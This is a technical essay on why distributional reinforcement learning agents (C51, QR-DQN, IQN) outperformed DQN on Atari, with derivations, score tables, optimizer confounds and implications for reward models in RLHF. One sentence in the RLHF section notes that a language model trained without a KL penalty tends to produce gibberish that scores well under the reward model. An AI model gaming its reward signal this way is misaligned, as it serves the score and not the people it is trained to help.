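# Why distributional reinforcement learning helped in games, and what that implies for reward modeling

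## The question and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Many agents do this by estimating the average total reward that would follow each available action. Distributional reinforcement learning is a family of methods that estimate which totals could follow each action and how probable each one is.

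Mathematicians had worked with such distributions since the 1970s, and machine learning researchers had mostly used them for special purposes such as handling risk. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued that they should be central to reinforcement learning, and built an agent, C51, to support the argument. C51's median score across 57 Atari games was 178% of a human player's, compared with 79% for the deep Q-network (DQN), the usual baseline.

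For each action, C51 estimated the probabilities of 51 possible totals. It then averaged the totals, weighted by their probabilities, and picked the action with the highest average, apart from an occasional random move. DQN also picks the action with the highest average. C51 therefore did not use what it had learned about the spread of outcomes when it chose a move. Bellemare and colleagues called it surprising that learning the distribution should affect the score at all. A year later, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the other recent distributional agents had worked the same way, with policies "based entirely on the mean".

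The puzzle extends beyond the Atari benchmark. Agents for other control problems now commonly use value predictors of this type, which *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as "widely adopted". In language-model training, *Start Classifying* (2026) reports gains from a predictor that outputs a histogram of values, although the training algorithm uses only the histogram's mean. Some researchers also want to use distributions in reward models, the networks that learn human preferences and supply the training signal for chatbots. Whether that is a good idea depends on why distributions helped in games.

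### Returns, values and bootstrapping

The *return* is the sum of the rewards an agent collects from some point on, with later rewards discounted. If the rewards are $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, the return is

$$Z = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The return is random because the same action in the same situation can lead to different totals. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the expected return. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, it estimates $Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[Z(s,a)]$, where $Z(s,a)$ is the return.

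Most agents learn values without waiting for a game to end and recording the total. They use Richard Bellman's identity, which relates the value now to the value one step later: $Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')]$, where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Suppose the agent values an action at 5, takes it, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state that it values at 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for the estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$, so training moves the estimate from 5 towards 6.4. This is called *bootstrapping*. Because the 6 is itself an estimate, Bellemare and colleagues use a textbook phrase for the procedure, to "learn a guess from a guess". The target is also *non-stationary*, meaning that it changes during training. If further training raises the 6 to a 7, the same recorded experience gives a target of 7.3.

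DQN, published in 2015, uses this method with a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs one value per action. It stores past transitions, draws random batches of them, and adjusts the network to reduce the *mean squared error* (MSE), the average squared difference between its prediction and the bootstrapped target. A copy of the network that is updated less often computes the targets, so they don't shift at every step.

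### What a distribution adds

A distributional agent replaces the single number $Q(s,a)$ with an estimate of the *return distribution*, the full probability distribution of $Z(s,a)$. Bootstrapping still works. The return from here has the same distribution as the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next step:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S',A')$$

The symbol $\overset{D}{=}$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. In practice, the agent takes its predicted distribution for the next state, scales it by $\gamma$, shifts it by the reward it just received, and uses the result as the training target.

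A simple example shows how the extra information is useful. Action A always gives a reward of 1, while action B gives 0 or 2.2 with equal probability.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| What DQN would learn | 1 | 1.1 |
| What a distributional agent would learn | a payoff of 1 with certainty | 0 with probability ½, 2.2 with probability ½ |
| Mean | 1 | 1.1 |
| Average of the worst half of outcomes | 1 | 0 |

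An agent that maximizes the mean picks B. A cautious agent might instead use the last row, which is an instance of *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst given fraction of outcomes. CVaR favours A for any fraction below about 92%. Another cautious rule applies a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to every payoff before averaging; A then scores 1 and B about 0.74. Dabney and colleagues define a *risk-sensitive policy* as one that depends on more than the mean of the outcomes, and both rules produce such policies. DQN can't follow either rule, because it estimates only the means, 1 and 1.1, which don't show that B's payoff depends on a coin toss.

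C51, however, chose the action with the highest estimated mean, so learning the distribution could change its decisions only by changing those estimates. A real agent has to estimate B's average of 1.1, and if its estimate drifts down to 0.95, it will pick A and lose 0.1 per round on average. If learning the distribution yields better estimates of the mean, the score goes up even though the agent never uses the spread. So the puzzle is more about training than decision-making. Why would a network learn better averages when its task is to predict something harder?

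Two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is spread in the outcomes themselves. An agent that has played B a million times still cannot tell what the next round will pay. *Epistemic uncertainty* is ignorance that more data would reduce, like that of an agent that has tried B three times, won each time, and concludes that B always pays 2.2. The return distribution describes aleatoric uncertainty, as both Bellemare and colleagues and Dabney and colleagues state explicitly, so a distributional agent can still be confidently wrong about the distribution.

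The distinction is less clear in Atari than in the gamble. The 2017 experiments ran the games in a deterministic emulator, where the same moves from the same starting point produce the same result. Bellemare and colleagues instead attribute the randomness to screens that do not show everything relevant, the agent's changing policy, and approximation errors. At least the last two are by-products of learning, and they would probably not look the same in a network trained on a fixed set of human judgments.

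### Reward models

Nobody can write a formula for how good an answer to an arbitrary question is, so developers of language models learn one from people's judgments. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers start from a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

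The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small added layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. The comparisons contain no scores, only winners and losers, and something has to connect the two. The standard connection is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each response $i$ a hidden score $r_i$ and assumes that the chance of preferring $i$ to $j$ is a logistic function of the score difference:

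$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero, unlike points in a video game. This is one of several limits on what we can learn from comparisons.

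Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is about 0.31 if the model scored the chosen response higher by 1, and about 1.31 if it scored the rejected one higher by 1. This loss is a *cross-entropy loss*, the standard loss for classification, which compares predicted with target probabilities. The two classes here are "the first response won" and "the second response won".

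The last stage uses the score as the reward and trains the language model, with policy $\pi$, to maximize $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response. The second term penalizes the policy for diverging from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Without this penalty, the language model tends to produce gibberish that scores well.

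A reward model and a value function can look much alike, since both are networks that output a rough measure of how good something is, but they have different roles. In Atari, the game supplies the reward, and the agent learns a value function from it. In preference training, the reward model supplies the reward. Lambert draws a related contrast about the data. Value functions in language-model training learn from the current policy's own output, so their targets change as the policy changes, whereas a reward model is given fixed targets in the form of human labels. Bellemare and colleagues made nearly the same distinction in 2017. They wrote that predicting a full distribution might seem an obvious thing to do in supervised learning, but that reinforcement learning differs because "there are no given targets".

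The usual argument for a *distributional reward model*, one that outputs a distribution of scores for a response, therefore starts from disagreement among people. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, gives the example of a response that some users find excellent and others find poor. The gamble above can describe this case. Suppose every reader rates response A at 1, while half of them rate response B at 0 and the other half rate it at 2.2. A model fitted to the average rating scores B higher, and its output doesn't show that half the readers disliked it. Dorka treats this spread as aleatoric, which seems right for a fixed population of readers, because asking more of them would measure the split more precisely but not remove it.

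### The reasons given in 2017

Bellemare and colleagues listed possible reasons why C51 worked so well, but did not claim to know the cause. They offered these reasons under one general condition, that "learning distributions matters in the presence of approximation", meaning when a network has to generalize across states because it cannot store an exact answer for each.

*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* first suggests that C51 helped by reducing *chattering*. An agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate can flip back and forth when two estimates are close, and each flip changes the training targets for earlier states. The paper suggests that C51's small gradient steps blend the alternating distributions and so dampen this effect. This is a slightly strange reason to put first, because the paper also proves that when the agent is improving its policy,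 the distributions can fail to settle even though their means converge. In the gamble, if A and B had almost equal means, a flip between them would hardly change the average but would replace a certain payoff with a coin toss.

State aliasing occurs when different underlying states look identical to the agent. In Pong, the exact timing of a reward depends on internal console registers that are not shown on screen. C51 predicted a distribution with two peaks, one for the point having already come and one for it still being to come. "A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning" argues that modelling both possibilities gives the network a steadier target than a fluctuating average.

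C51's richer set of predictions may also help. It learns 51 probabilities per action where DQN learns one value, and each probability is an *auxiliary task*, an extra prediction that may improve the network's internal features. Researchers had tried auxiliary tasks before, but "A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning" notes that C51's have the advantage of being tightly coupled to how well the agent plays.

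The remaining two reasons concern the form of the prediction. One is inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into a learning method. C51 only represents returns between −10 and 10 and treats anything more extreme as the nearest endpoint. That might simplify the problem, although a similar clipping of values made DQN significantly worse in most games. The other is that optimization is well behaved, since cross-entropy between sets of probabilities is comparatively easy to minimize. However, the authors also report that early trials with a related loss on continuous distributions were not fruitful.

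Risk is missing from the list because C51 does not use it to choose actions. It still belongs among the candidate explanations because many people think of it first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates distributional reinforcement learning with two actions that have similar means but different spreads, and connects it to risk-sensitive fields such as robotics and finance.

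### Three explanations and what each predicts

Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, condensed the 2017 list to chattering, optimization and auxiliary tasks. A slightly different grouping is more useful for comparing games with reward models: sensitivity to risk, better features from extra prediction tasks, and easier optimization. Chattering goes under optimization, and so does the bounded range, because a loss can have a bounded range without modelling returns at all. State aliasing is harder to place, because a "more stable target" helps optimization, but the benefit would come from the true shape of the return distribution and not just from the type of loss.

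If sensitivity to risk explains the gains, they should depend on the decision rule. Changing only how a trained distributional agent picks actions, with its network unchanged, should change its score, and an agent restricted to the mean should have little or no advantage over DQN. The C51 result already counts heavily against this explanation of the original gains. Atari benchmarks also report average scores, and in the gamble a cautious player loses 0.1 per round on average. Caution could therefore raise an average score only indirectly, for example by offsetting value estimates that are too optimistic, or by keeping the agent alive long enough to learn from later parts of a game. Both effects are possible, and an experiment can test for them.

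If the auxiliary-task explanation is right, gains should grow with the number of predictions, and the network should learn better features. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) favours this explanation, naming the richer set of training signals as one of the main reasons for the improvement. One direct test would be to freeze the lower layers of a trained distributional agent and a trained DQN, train a new output layer on each, and see whether the distributional agent's features support better predictions. Another would be to train DQN on extra predictions unrelated to the return distribution and see whether it catches up. C51 improved with more return levels, but this is weaker evidence because adding levels also makes the grid finer, and a finer grid can represent the returns more accurately.

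If the optimization account is right, a classification loss should help even without a return distribution. The main way to test this is with *HL-Gauss*, a loss that spreads a single target number into a bell-shaped histogram and trains the network to match it using cross-entropy. For action B in the gamble, C51 would learn two spikes, at 0 and 2.2. HL-Gauss, given the average of 1.1 as its target, would learn one hump around 1.1, a payoff B never produces. Both histograms have the right mean, but only C51's describes the gamble. If HL-Gauss does as well as C51, then knowing the real distribution was not what helped. If C51 stays ahead in games with a lot of hidden state, that gives the aliasing argument some support.

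The optimization account has a plausible mechanism. Under squared error, the gradient with respect to the network's output is proportional to the error, so an error of 10 produces a gradient ten times as large as an error of 1. Under cross-entropy, the gradient for each output is the predicted probability minus the target probability, which can never exceed 1 in size. *How Does Return Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?* (2022) reports smaller gradients in distributional agents, which is consistent with this mechanism. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the benefit of cross-entropy to how well it handles noisy and non-stationary targets. If this is right, reward models may have less to gain, because their labels, though possibly noisy, don't change during training, and their usual loss is already cross-entropy.

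The auxiliary-task and optimization accounts are hard to separate. An HL-Gauss network outputs dozens of probabilities where DQN outputs one value, so if HL-Gauss outperforms squared error, the gain could come from the extra outputs rather than the loss. An experiment that separates the two accounts has to hold the number of outputs fixed and vary only the targets.

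## How C51, QR-DQN and IQN work and what they scored on Atari

C51, QR-DQN and IQN modify DQN. They keep its convolutional network, store of past transitions and slowly updated target network, but change the output layer and the loss. The output layer determines which kinds of return distribution the network can represent, and the loss determines how training corrects errors in the predicted distribution.

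### C51

C51 describes every return distribution with the same fixed set of possible returns, called *atoms*. With $N$ atoms between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, they are

$$z_i = V_{\min} + i\,\Delta z, \quad i = 0, \dots, N-1, \qquad \Delta z = \frac{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}{N-1}$$

C51 has 51 atoms spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10. The range can be this narrow because Atari agents of this family train on clipped rewards, where any reward above 1 counts as 1 and any reward below −1 counts as −1.

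For each action, the network outputs 51 unrestricted numbers $\theta_i$, and a softmax function turns them into positive probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i(s,a) = \frac{e^{\theta_i(s,a)}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j(s,a)}}$$

Training changes these probabilities but not the atoms. Suppose the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$. One training step on this transition works as follows.

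1. The target network predicts a distribution for every action in $s'$, and C51 selects the action $a^*$ whose distribution has the highest mean.
2. C51 multiplies each atom of that distribution by $\gamma$ and adds $r$. Atom $z_j$ moves to $r + \gamma z_j$ and keeps its probability.
3. The moved atoms usually fall between the fixed ones, so C51 splits the probability of each between the two nearest fixed atoms, with the larger share going to the nearer one. This step is the *projection*.
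4. The projected probabilities $m_i$ become the target, and training reduces the cross-entropy $-\sum_i m_i \log p_i(s,a)$.

In symbols, the projection is

$$m_i = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \left[\, 1 - \frac{\left| [r + \gamma z_j]_{V_{\min}}^{V_{\max}} - z_i \right|}{\Delta z} \,\right]_0^1 p_j(s', a^*)$$

where $[x]_a^b$ means $x$ limited to the range from $a$ to $b$.

A small example of the projection uses five atoms, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the predicted distribution for the next state puts probability 0.5 on each of 0 and 2.

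| Atom in the next state | Probability | Moves to | Share of each fixed atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0.5 to atom 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 | 0.1 to atom 2, 0.4 to atom 3 |

The target is therefore 0.5 on atom 1, 0.1 on atom 2 and 0.4 on atom 3. Its mean is 0.5 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.9. DQN would use the next state's average value of 1 to compute 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the two agents train towards the same mean.

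The projection does increase the variance, from 0.81 for the outcomes 1 and 2.8 to 0.89 afterwards. In the IQN paper, Dabney and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which C51 preserves the mean but overestimates the variance. C51 preserves the mean only when the updated returns stay inside its range. A next-state return of 4 would move to 4.6, and C51 would put it back at 4.

In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) built C51 into a larger agent and found that actual returns were often above 10, the highest return the agent could predict, so it underestimated them. They suspect this helped, because DQN-style agents tend to overestimate returns. These agents pick the highest of several noisy estimates, which favours estimates that are too high by chance.

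In the same example, C51 also has more to correct than DQN. Suppose C51 currently predicts a probability of 0.2 for each of the five atoms, which gives a mean of 2. DQN, with an estimate of 2 and a target of 1.9, would have an error of 0.1 and hardly change. C51's gradients on the five outputs (predicted minus target probability) are 0.2, −0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2, so it makes a larger update even though its mean is already nearly right.

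Bellemare and colleagues also tried a version with only two atoms, one at each end of the range. This version learns a single probability, which encodes only the mean of the distribution. It still beat DQN in three of their five tuning games, which is weak early evidence, given so few games, that cross-entropy can help without a real return distribution.

### QR-DQN

C51 is trained with a different measure of error from the one used in the theory behind it. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, repeated distributional updates converge to the true return distribution. They measured the error by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. C51 instead minimizes cross-entropy, because the Wasserstein distance can give useless gradients when training uses one sample at a time.

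Action B from the previous section, which pays 0 or 2.2 with equal probability, shows the problem. Suppose the network puts probability $p$ on 0 and the rest on 2.2. The distance between this prediction and the true distribution is $2.2\,|p - 0.5|$, which is smallest at the correct value, $p = 0.5$. But each round produces only one outcome. The distance to an outcome of 0 is $2.2(1-p)$ and the distance to an outcome of 2.2 is $2.2p$. Their average is 1.1 for every $p$, so the gradient is zero on average and doesn't move $p$ toward 0.5.

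Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns, the reverse of C51. For each action, QR-DQN outputs $N$ returns $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, each with probability $1/N$. The final agent uses 200 of them. Each one estimates a *quantile*, the value below which a given fraction of outcomes falls. The fractions are the midpoints $\hat\tau_i = (2i-1)/2N$, so with $N = 4$ the agent would estimate the 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% quantiles.

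Quantile regression, a method from statistics that economists use widely, trains each location. If $u$ is the target minus the estimate, the loss for the quantile at fraction $\tau$ is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\, u & \text{if } u \ge 0 \ \text{(the estimate is too low)} \\ (1-\tau)\, |u| & \text{if } u < 0 \ \text{(the estimate is too high)} \end{cases}$$

The sentence that introduces this loss in the QR-DQN paper swaps the two weights, but the paper's formula is correct and matches the one above. For the 90% quantile, an estimate that is too low by 1 gives a loss of 0.9, and one that is too high by 1 gives a loss of 0.1. Each target above the estimate therefore raises it nine times as much as a target below lowers it. These changes balance when nine in ten targets lie below the estimate, which is the definition of the 90% quantile.

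In the projection example, the moved outcomes were 1 and 2.8 with equal probability. With four locations, QR-DQN would learn 1, 1, 2.8 and 2.8, which gives the right mean and variance. QR-DQN needs no projection and no range chosen in advance, but with few locations it can miss rare events. If an action pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, all four quantiles are 0 and so is the estimated mean, although the true mean is 1. With 200 locations, 20 of them settle at 10 and the estimated mean is 1.

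The targets come from bootstrapping, as in C51. QR-DQN picks the next action $a^*$ by its mean and compares every predicted location with every target location:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \rho_{\hat\tau_i}\big( r + \gamma\,\theta_j(s',a^*) - \theta_i(s,a) \big)$$

The plain quantile loss has a kink at zero, so its gradient does not shrink as an estimate approaches its target. Dabney and colleagues suspected that this would hurt a neural network and also tried a smoother version. It uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

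$$\mathcal{L}_\kappa(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 & \text{if } |u| \le \kappa \\ \kappa\left(|u| - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The *quantile Huber loss* multiplies the Huber loss by $\tau$ when the estimate is too low and by $1-\tau$ when it is too high. The main version of QR-DQN sets $\kappa = 1$. This makes the loss quadratic for errors of size up to 1, so the locations it learns are not exact quantiles.

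DQN's code clips the gradient of its squared error, which makes its loss a Huber loss with $\kappa = 1$, as Dabney and colleagues point out. QR-DQN with a single quantile at the 50% mark would minimize exactly half of that loss. QR-DQN's output layer and loss therefore differ from DQN's only in the number of quantiles.

### IQN

QR-DQN has a separate output for each of its 200 fractions. An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the fraction $\tau$ as an input and outputs the matching quantile of the return, so it can estimate any quantile.

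The convolutional layers process the screen as in DQN and produce a list of features. A small extra layer computes 64 cosines of $\tau$, $\cos(\pi i \tau)$ for $i = 0, \dots, 63$, and turns them into a second list of the same length. IQN multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and DQN's remaining layers turn the product into one number per action, $Z_\tau(s,a)$. The multiplication forces the network to combine the screen features with $\tau$, which it could more easily ignore if $\tau$ were just one more input.

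For each training step, IQN draws $N$ random fractions $\tau_i$ for the prediction and $N'$ separate ones $\tau'_j$ for the target, all uniformly between 0 and 1. It then applies the quantile Huber loss to every pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N'} \rho^{\kappa}_{\tau_i}\big( r + \gamma Z_{\tau'_j}(s',a^*) - Z_{\tau_i}(s,a) \big)$$

To choose a move, IQN estimates each action's mean return by averaging $Z_\tau(s,a)$ over 32 random fractions $\tau$. Drawing fractions only from the low end would make the agent cautious. Dabney and colleagues tried this on six games but used the ordinary mean for the full benchmark, so the scores below are for a risk-neutral agent.

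### Scores on 57 games

The benchmark consists of 57 Atari games whose scores have very different scales. Researchers therefore convert each into a *human-normalized score*, on which random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%:

$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Each agent trained for 200 million frames. After every million frames, the researchers paused learning to test the agent, and reported its best test result in each game. The table combines Bellemare and colleagues' published C51 results with those from the QR-DQN and IQN papers.

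| Agent | Mean | Median | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 1 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 1 |
| QR-DQN, as first published | 915% | 211% | – |
| QR-DQN, rerun for the IQN paper | 864% | 193% | 3 |
| IQN | 1019% | 218% | 5 |

With the plain quantile loss instead of the Huber version, QR-DQN scored 881% and 199%.

The mean scores need careful interpretation because a few games dominate them. The first published mean for C51 was 1,010%, and an erratum later reduced it to 701%. The whole difference came from Atlantis, where test episodes had run past the usual limit of 30 minutes. With the limit in place, C51's Atlantis score fell from 22,824% to 5,199%, which lowered the mean over 57 games by 309 points. The median stayed at 178%. The corrected Atlantis score still contributes 91 of the 701 points in the mean.

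Medians are steadier, but they are still uncertain with only one or a few runs per game. QR-DQN's median fell by 18 points in the rerun. When Hessel and colleagues trained C51 again with their own code, they got a median of 164% instead of 178%. Reporting the best test result also inflates scores, because an agent's performance fluctuates and repeated testing is likely to catch a high point. Schmidt and Schmied (2021) found in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* that testing twice as many snapshots of their own agent raised its apparent performance by about 10%.

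Differences of 10 or 20 points between C51, QR-DQN and IQN therefore mean little, and the agents' ranking depends on the measure. The IQN paper also reports each agent's average gap to human performance in the games where it does worse than humans. C51 does better than QR-DQN on this measure, with a gap of 0.152 compared with 0.165. IQN has the smallest gap, at 0.141, and DQN has a gap of 0.334.

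The lead over DQN is much larger than any of these fluctuations, and it persisted under different test conditions. When games started from positions taken from human play, which the agents could not have memorized, the median scores were 68% for DQN, 125% for C51 and 162% for IQN. Bellemare and colleagues also tested C51 on an emulator that rejects the agent's chosen action on a quarter of the frames, and C51 still had an advantage over DQN.

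C51 outscored DQN in 50 of the 57 games. It scored far higher in some games that rarely give rewards, with 1,520 points to DQN's 163 in Venture and 15,095 to 147 in Private Eye. DQN scored higher in a few games, including Robotank and Star Gunner, and both agents scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

### The change of optimizer

The agents in the table also differ in other ways, so these results don't show that the distribution caused the gain. One important difference is the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into changes to the network's weights. DQN used RMSProp, which scales each step according to the recent size of the gradients. QR-DQN replaced it with Adam, which also smooths the gradients over time. The QR-DQN paper lists this as one of three modifications to DQN, along with the output layer and the loss. C51 also switched to Adam, as Bellemare and colleagues mention in an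 appendix.

Both teams also tuned Adam's settings on five games before the full test. The DQN scores came from earlier work, so the 99-point gap between the medians of DQN and C51 combines the effect of learning a distribution with that of using a newer, tuned optimizer.

Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) showed in *Revisiting Rainbow* that this could matter a great deal. They trained ordinary DQN on 60 Atari games, with five runs each, using either the original RMSProp optimizer and Huber loss or Adam and the mean squared error. DQN with Adam and the squared error did better in the overwhelming majority of games, though neither version learned a return distribution. The better loss also depended on the optimizer, since with RMSProp the Huber loss tended to do better than the squared error. This would explain why DQN's designers chose the Huber loss in 2015.

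It is harder to say how much of C51's lead a modern DQN would remove. The result also does not hold for every agent. Schmidt and Schmied compared the same two losses in a modified Rainbow agent and saw no benefit from the squared error. Still, DQN's 79% is too low a baseline for measuring how much learning the distribution helps, and a better test holds the optimizer fixed.

### Taking the distribution out of Rainbow

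The Rainbow agent offers such a test, because every version of it uses Adam. Hessel and colleagues combined DQN with six improvements that other researchers had published separately:

- C51's return distribution
- double Q-learning, which counteracts overestimation
- prioritized replay, which trains more often on surprising transitions
- multi-step learning, which adds up several real rewards before bootstrapping
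- dueling networks, which estimate the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action
- noisy layers, which make the agent explore

The full Rainbow agent reached a median of 223%. Hessel and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Removing prioritized replay or multi-step learning hurt performance most, followed by removing the return distribution. The agent without the return distribution did as well as full Rainbow for the first 40 million of the 200 million frames, then began to fall behind, mainly in games where the agents were already near or above human level.

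Removing the distribution from Rainbow gives better evidence of a real benefit than the comparison with DQN, but it doesn't fully isolate the distribution's effect. Rainbow also uses the distributional loss to decide which transitions to replay, so removing the distribution changes the replay too.

The late start is puzzling, because QR-DQN was far ahead of DQN from the beginning. In the IQN paper, DQN averaged 32% and QR-DQN 144% on six games over the first 10 million frames. Adam may have produced part of that early lead. Or Rainbow's other components, especially multi-step learning and prioritized replay, may already make early learning so fast that the distribution adds little. The published results are compatible with both explanations.

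Schmidt and Schmied later got a similar result with a faster version of Rainbow. They used a larger network, bigger batches and a higher learning rate, and stopped after 10 million frames. Removing the return distribution made no significant difference to the final score or the speed of learning, so they left it out. Replacing C51's distribution with QR-DQN's made no significant difference either. They note that this agrees with the original Rainbow ablation, in which removing the distribution had no visible effect before 40 million frames.

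Without a return distribution, Schmidt and Schmied's agent reached a median score of 206% and beat humans in 39 of 53 games after 10 million frames. Hessel and colleagues' experiment left open the possibility that the distribution matters once an agent plays well, however long that takes. Since Schmidt and Schmied's agent played well this early and did no worse without the distribution, the length of training may matter more than the level of play. This reading is tentative because they tested their design choices on only five games.

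Learning the distribution can also lower performance. Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated the Rainbow study on problems small enough to run many times. They used four classic control tasks, with 100 runs each, and five miniature Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid, with 10 runs each. All agents used the Adam optimizer. Adding C51's distribution to DQN could lower performance on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum, and on the miniature version of Freeway. Removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped on MountainCar and the miniature Seaquest, but it seemed necessary on LunarLander. The full combination was still the best overall, as in the original study.

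Simple inputs alone don't seem to explain these failures. Acrobot describes its state with six numbers, so the network has few features to learn and extra predictions may have little to improve. But the distribution helped on LunarLander, whose input is also just a short list of positions, speeds and contact readings. How the distribution was represented also mattered. Replacing C51's atoms with QR-DQN's quantiles made Rainbow worse on the control tasks and better on most of the miniature games. Obando-Ceron and Castro suggest that quantiles may work better with convolutional networks, which they used only for the games.

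In the same experiments, DQN trained with Adam and the mean squared error did much better on these small tasks than with the Huber loss, and sometimes it beat the full Rainbow agent. In those cases, changing the loss used to learn the mean helped more than learning the distribution and adding Rainbow's other five improvements combined.

### Atari agents in 2025 and 2026

In 2018, IQN's median of 218% nearly matched Rainbow's, but later agents have surpassed both. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) credits the field's main milestones to later agents, including MuZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, and Agent57, which in 2020 became the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. According to Schmidt and Schmied, Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to do so, about 390 times as many as C51 or IQN.

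Researchers still use Atari games, as in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), but high scores impress people less than they used to. *JAXtari* (2026), which presents a fast and easily modified version of the Atari environment, cites work on whether agents cope with altered games, including a paper titled "Deep reinforcement learning agents are not even close to human intelligence". Scores on the standard games can't settle that question, but they can still show which of two training methods works better under equal conditions, which is enough to compare learning distributions with learning averages.

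Textbooks now treat the three agents as established material. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers them in an early chapter on DQN's successors, long before the chapters on human feedback and reasoning models. The agents behind the good Atari results also had a new optimizer, so *Learning to Play* (2026) is too quick to take those results as proof that the distributional perspective is important.

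Researchers still use C51 as a test agent. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained it on 26 games for 5 million frames, keeping its 51 atoms, its range from −10 to 10 and the Adam optimizer. In Rainbow, the distribution took 40 million frames, eight times as long, to make a visible difference.

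## What theory says about when learning a distribution changes the result

The Atari comparisons changed the optimizer and other parts of the agent as well as what it predicted. A mathematical comparison can hold everything fixed except what the agent learns. Lyle and colleagues did this with a method called *coupled updates*. Two learners receive the same states, actions and rewards in the same order. One keeps an ordinary value estimate $Q_t$ and the other keeps a return distribution $Z_t$. They start with the same means, so $\mathbb{E}[Z_0(s,a)] = Q_0(s,a)$ for every state and action. The two learning rules are *expectation-equivalent* if, for any sequence of experience, the mean of $Z_t$ equals $Q_t$ at every later step. An agent that acts only on means would then play identically with either rule.

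### When the means stay equal

The simplest learner is *tabular*: it stores a separate estimate for each state and action. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, and then takes $a'$ in $s'$. With learning rate $\alpha$, the ordinary update is

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma Q_t(s',a')\big)$$

The distributional counterpart mixes the old distribution with the target distribution in the same proportions:

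$$P_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_t(s,a) + \alpha\,P'_t$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the distribution of $Z_t(s,a)$, and $P'_t$ is the distribution of $r + \gamma Z_t(s',a')$. The mean of a mixture is the same mixture of the means. If the two learners agree at step $t$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_{t+1}(s,a)] = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma Q_t(s',a')\big) = Q_{t+1}(s,a)$$

They agree at the start, so by induction they always agree. C51's projection preserves the mean as long as its range covers every possible return, so in that case it does not affect the argument.

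The five-atom example from the previous section shows this. The prediction put probability 0.2 on each atom, with a mean of 2, and the target had a mean of 1.9. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the mixture update gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.23, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.18. Their mean is 1.99, and the ordinary update also moves the estimate from 2 to 1.99.

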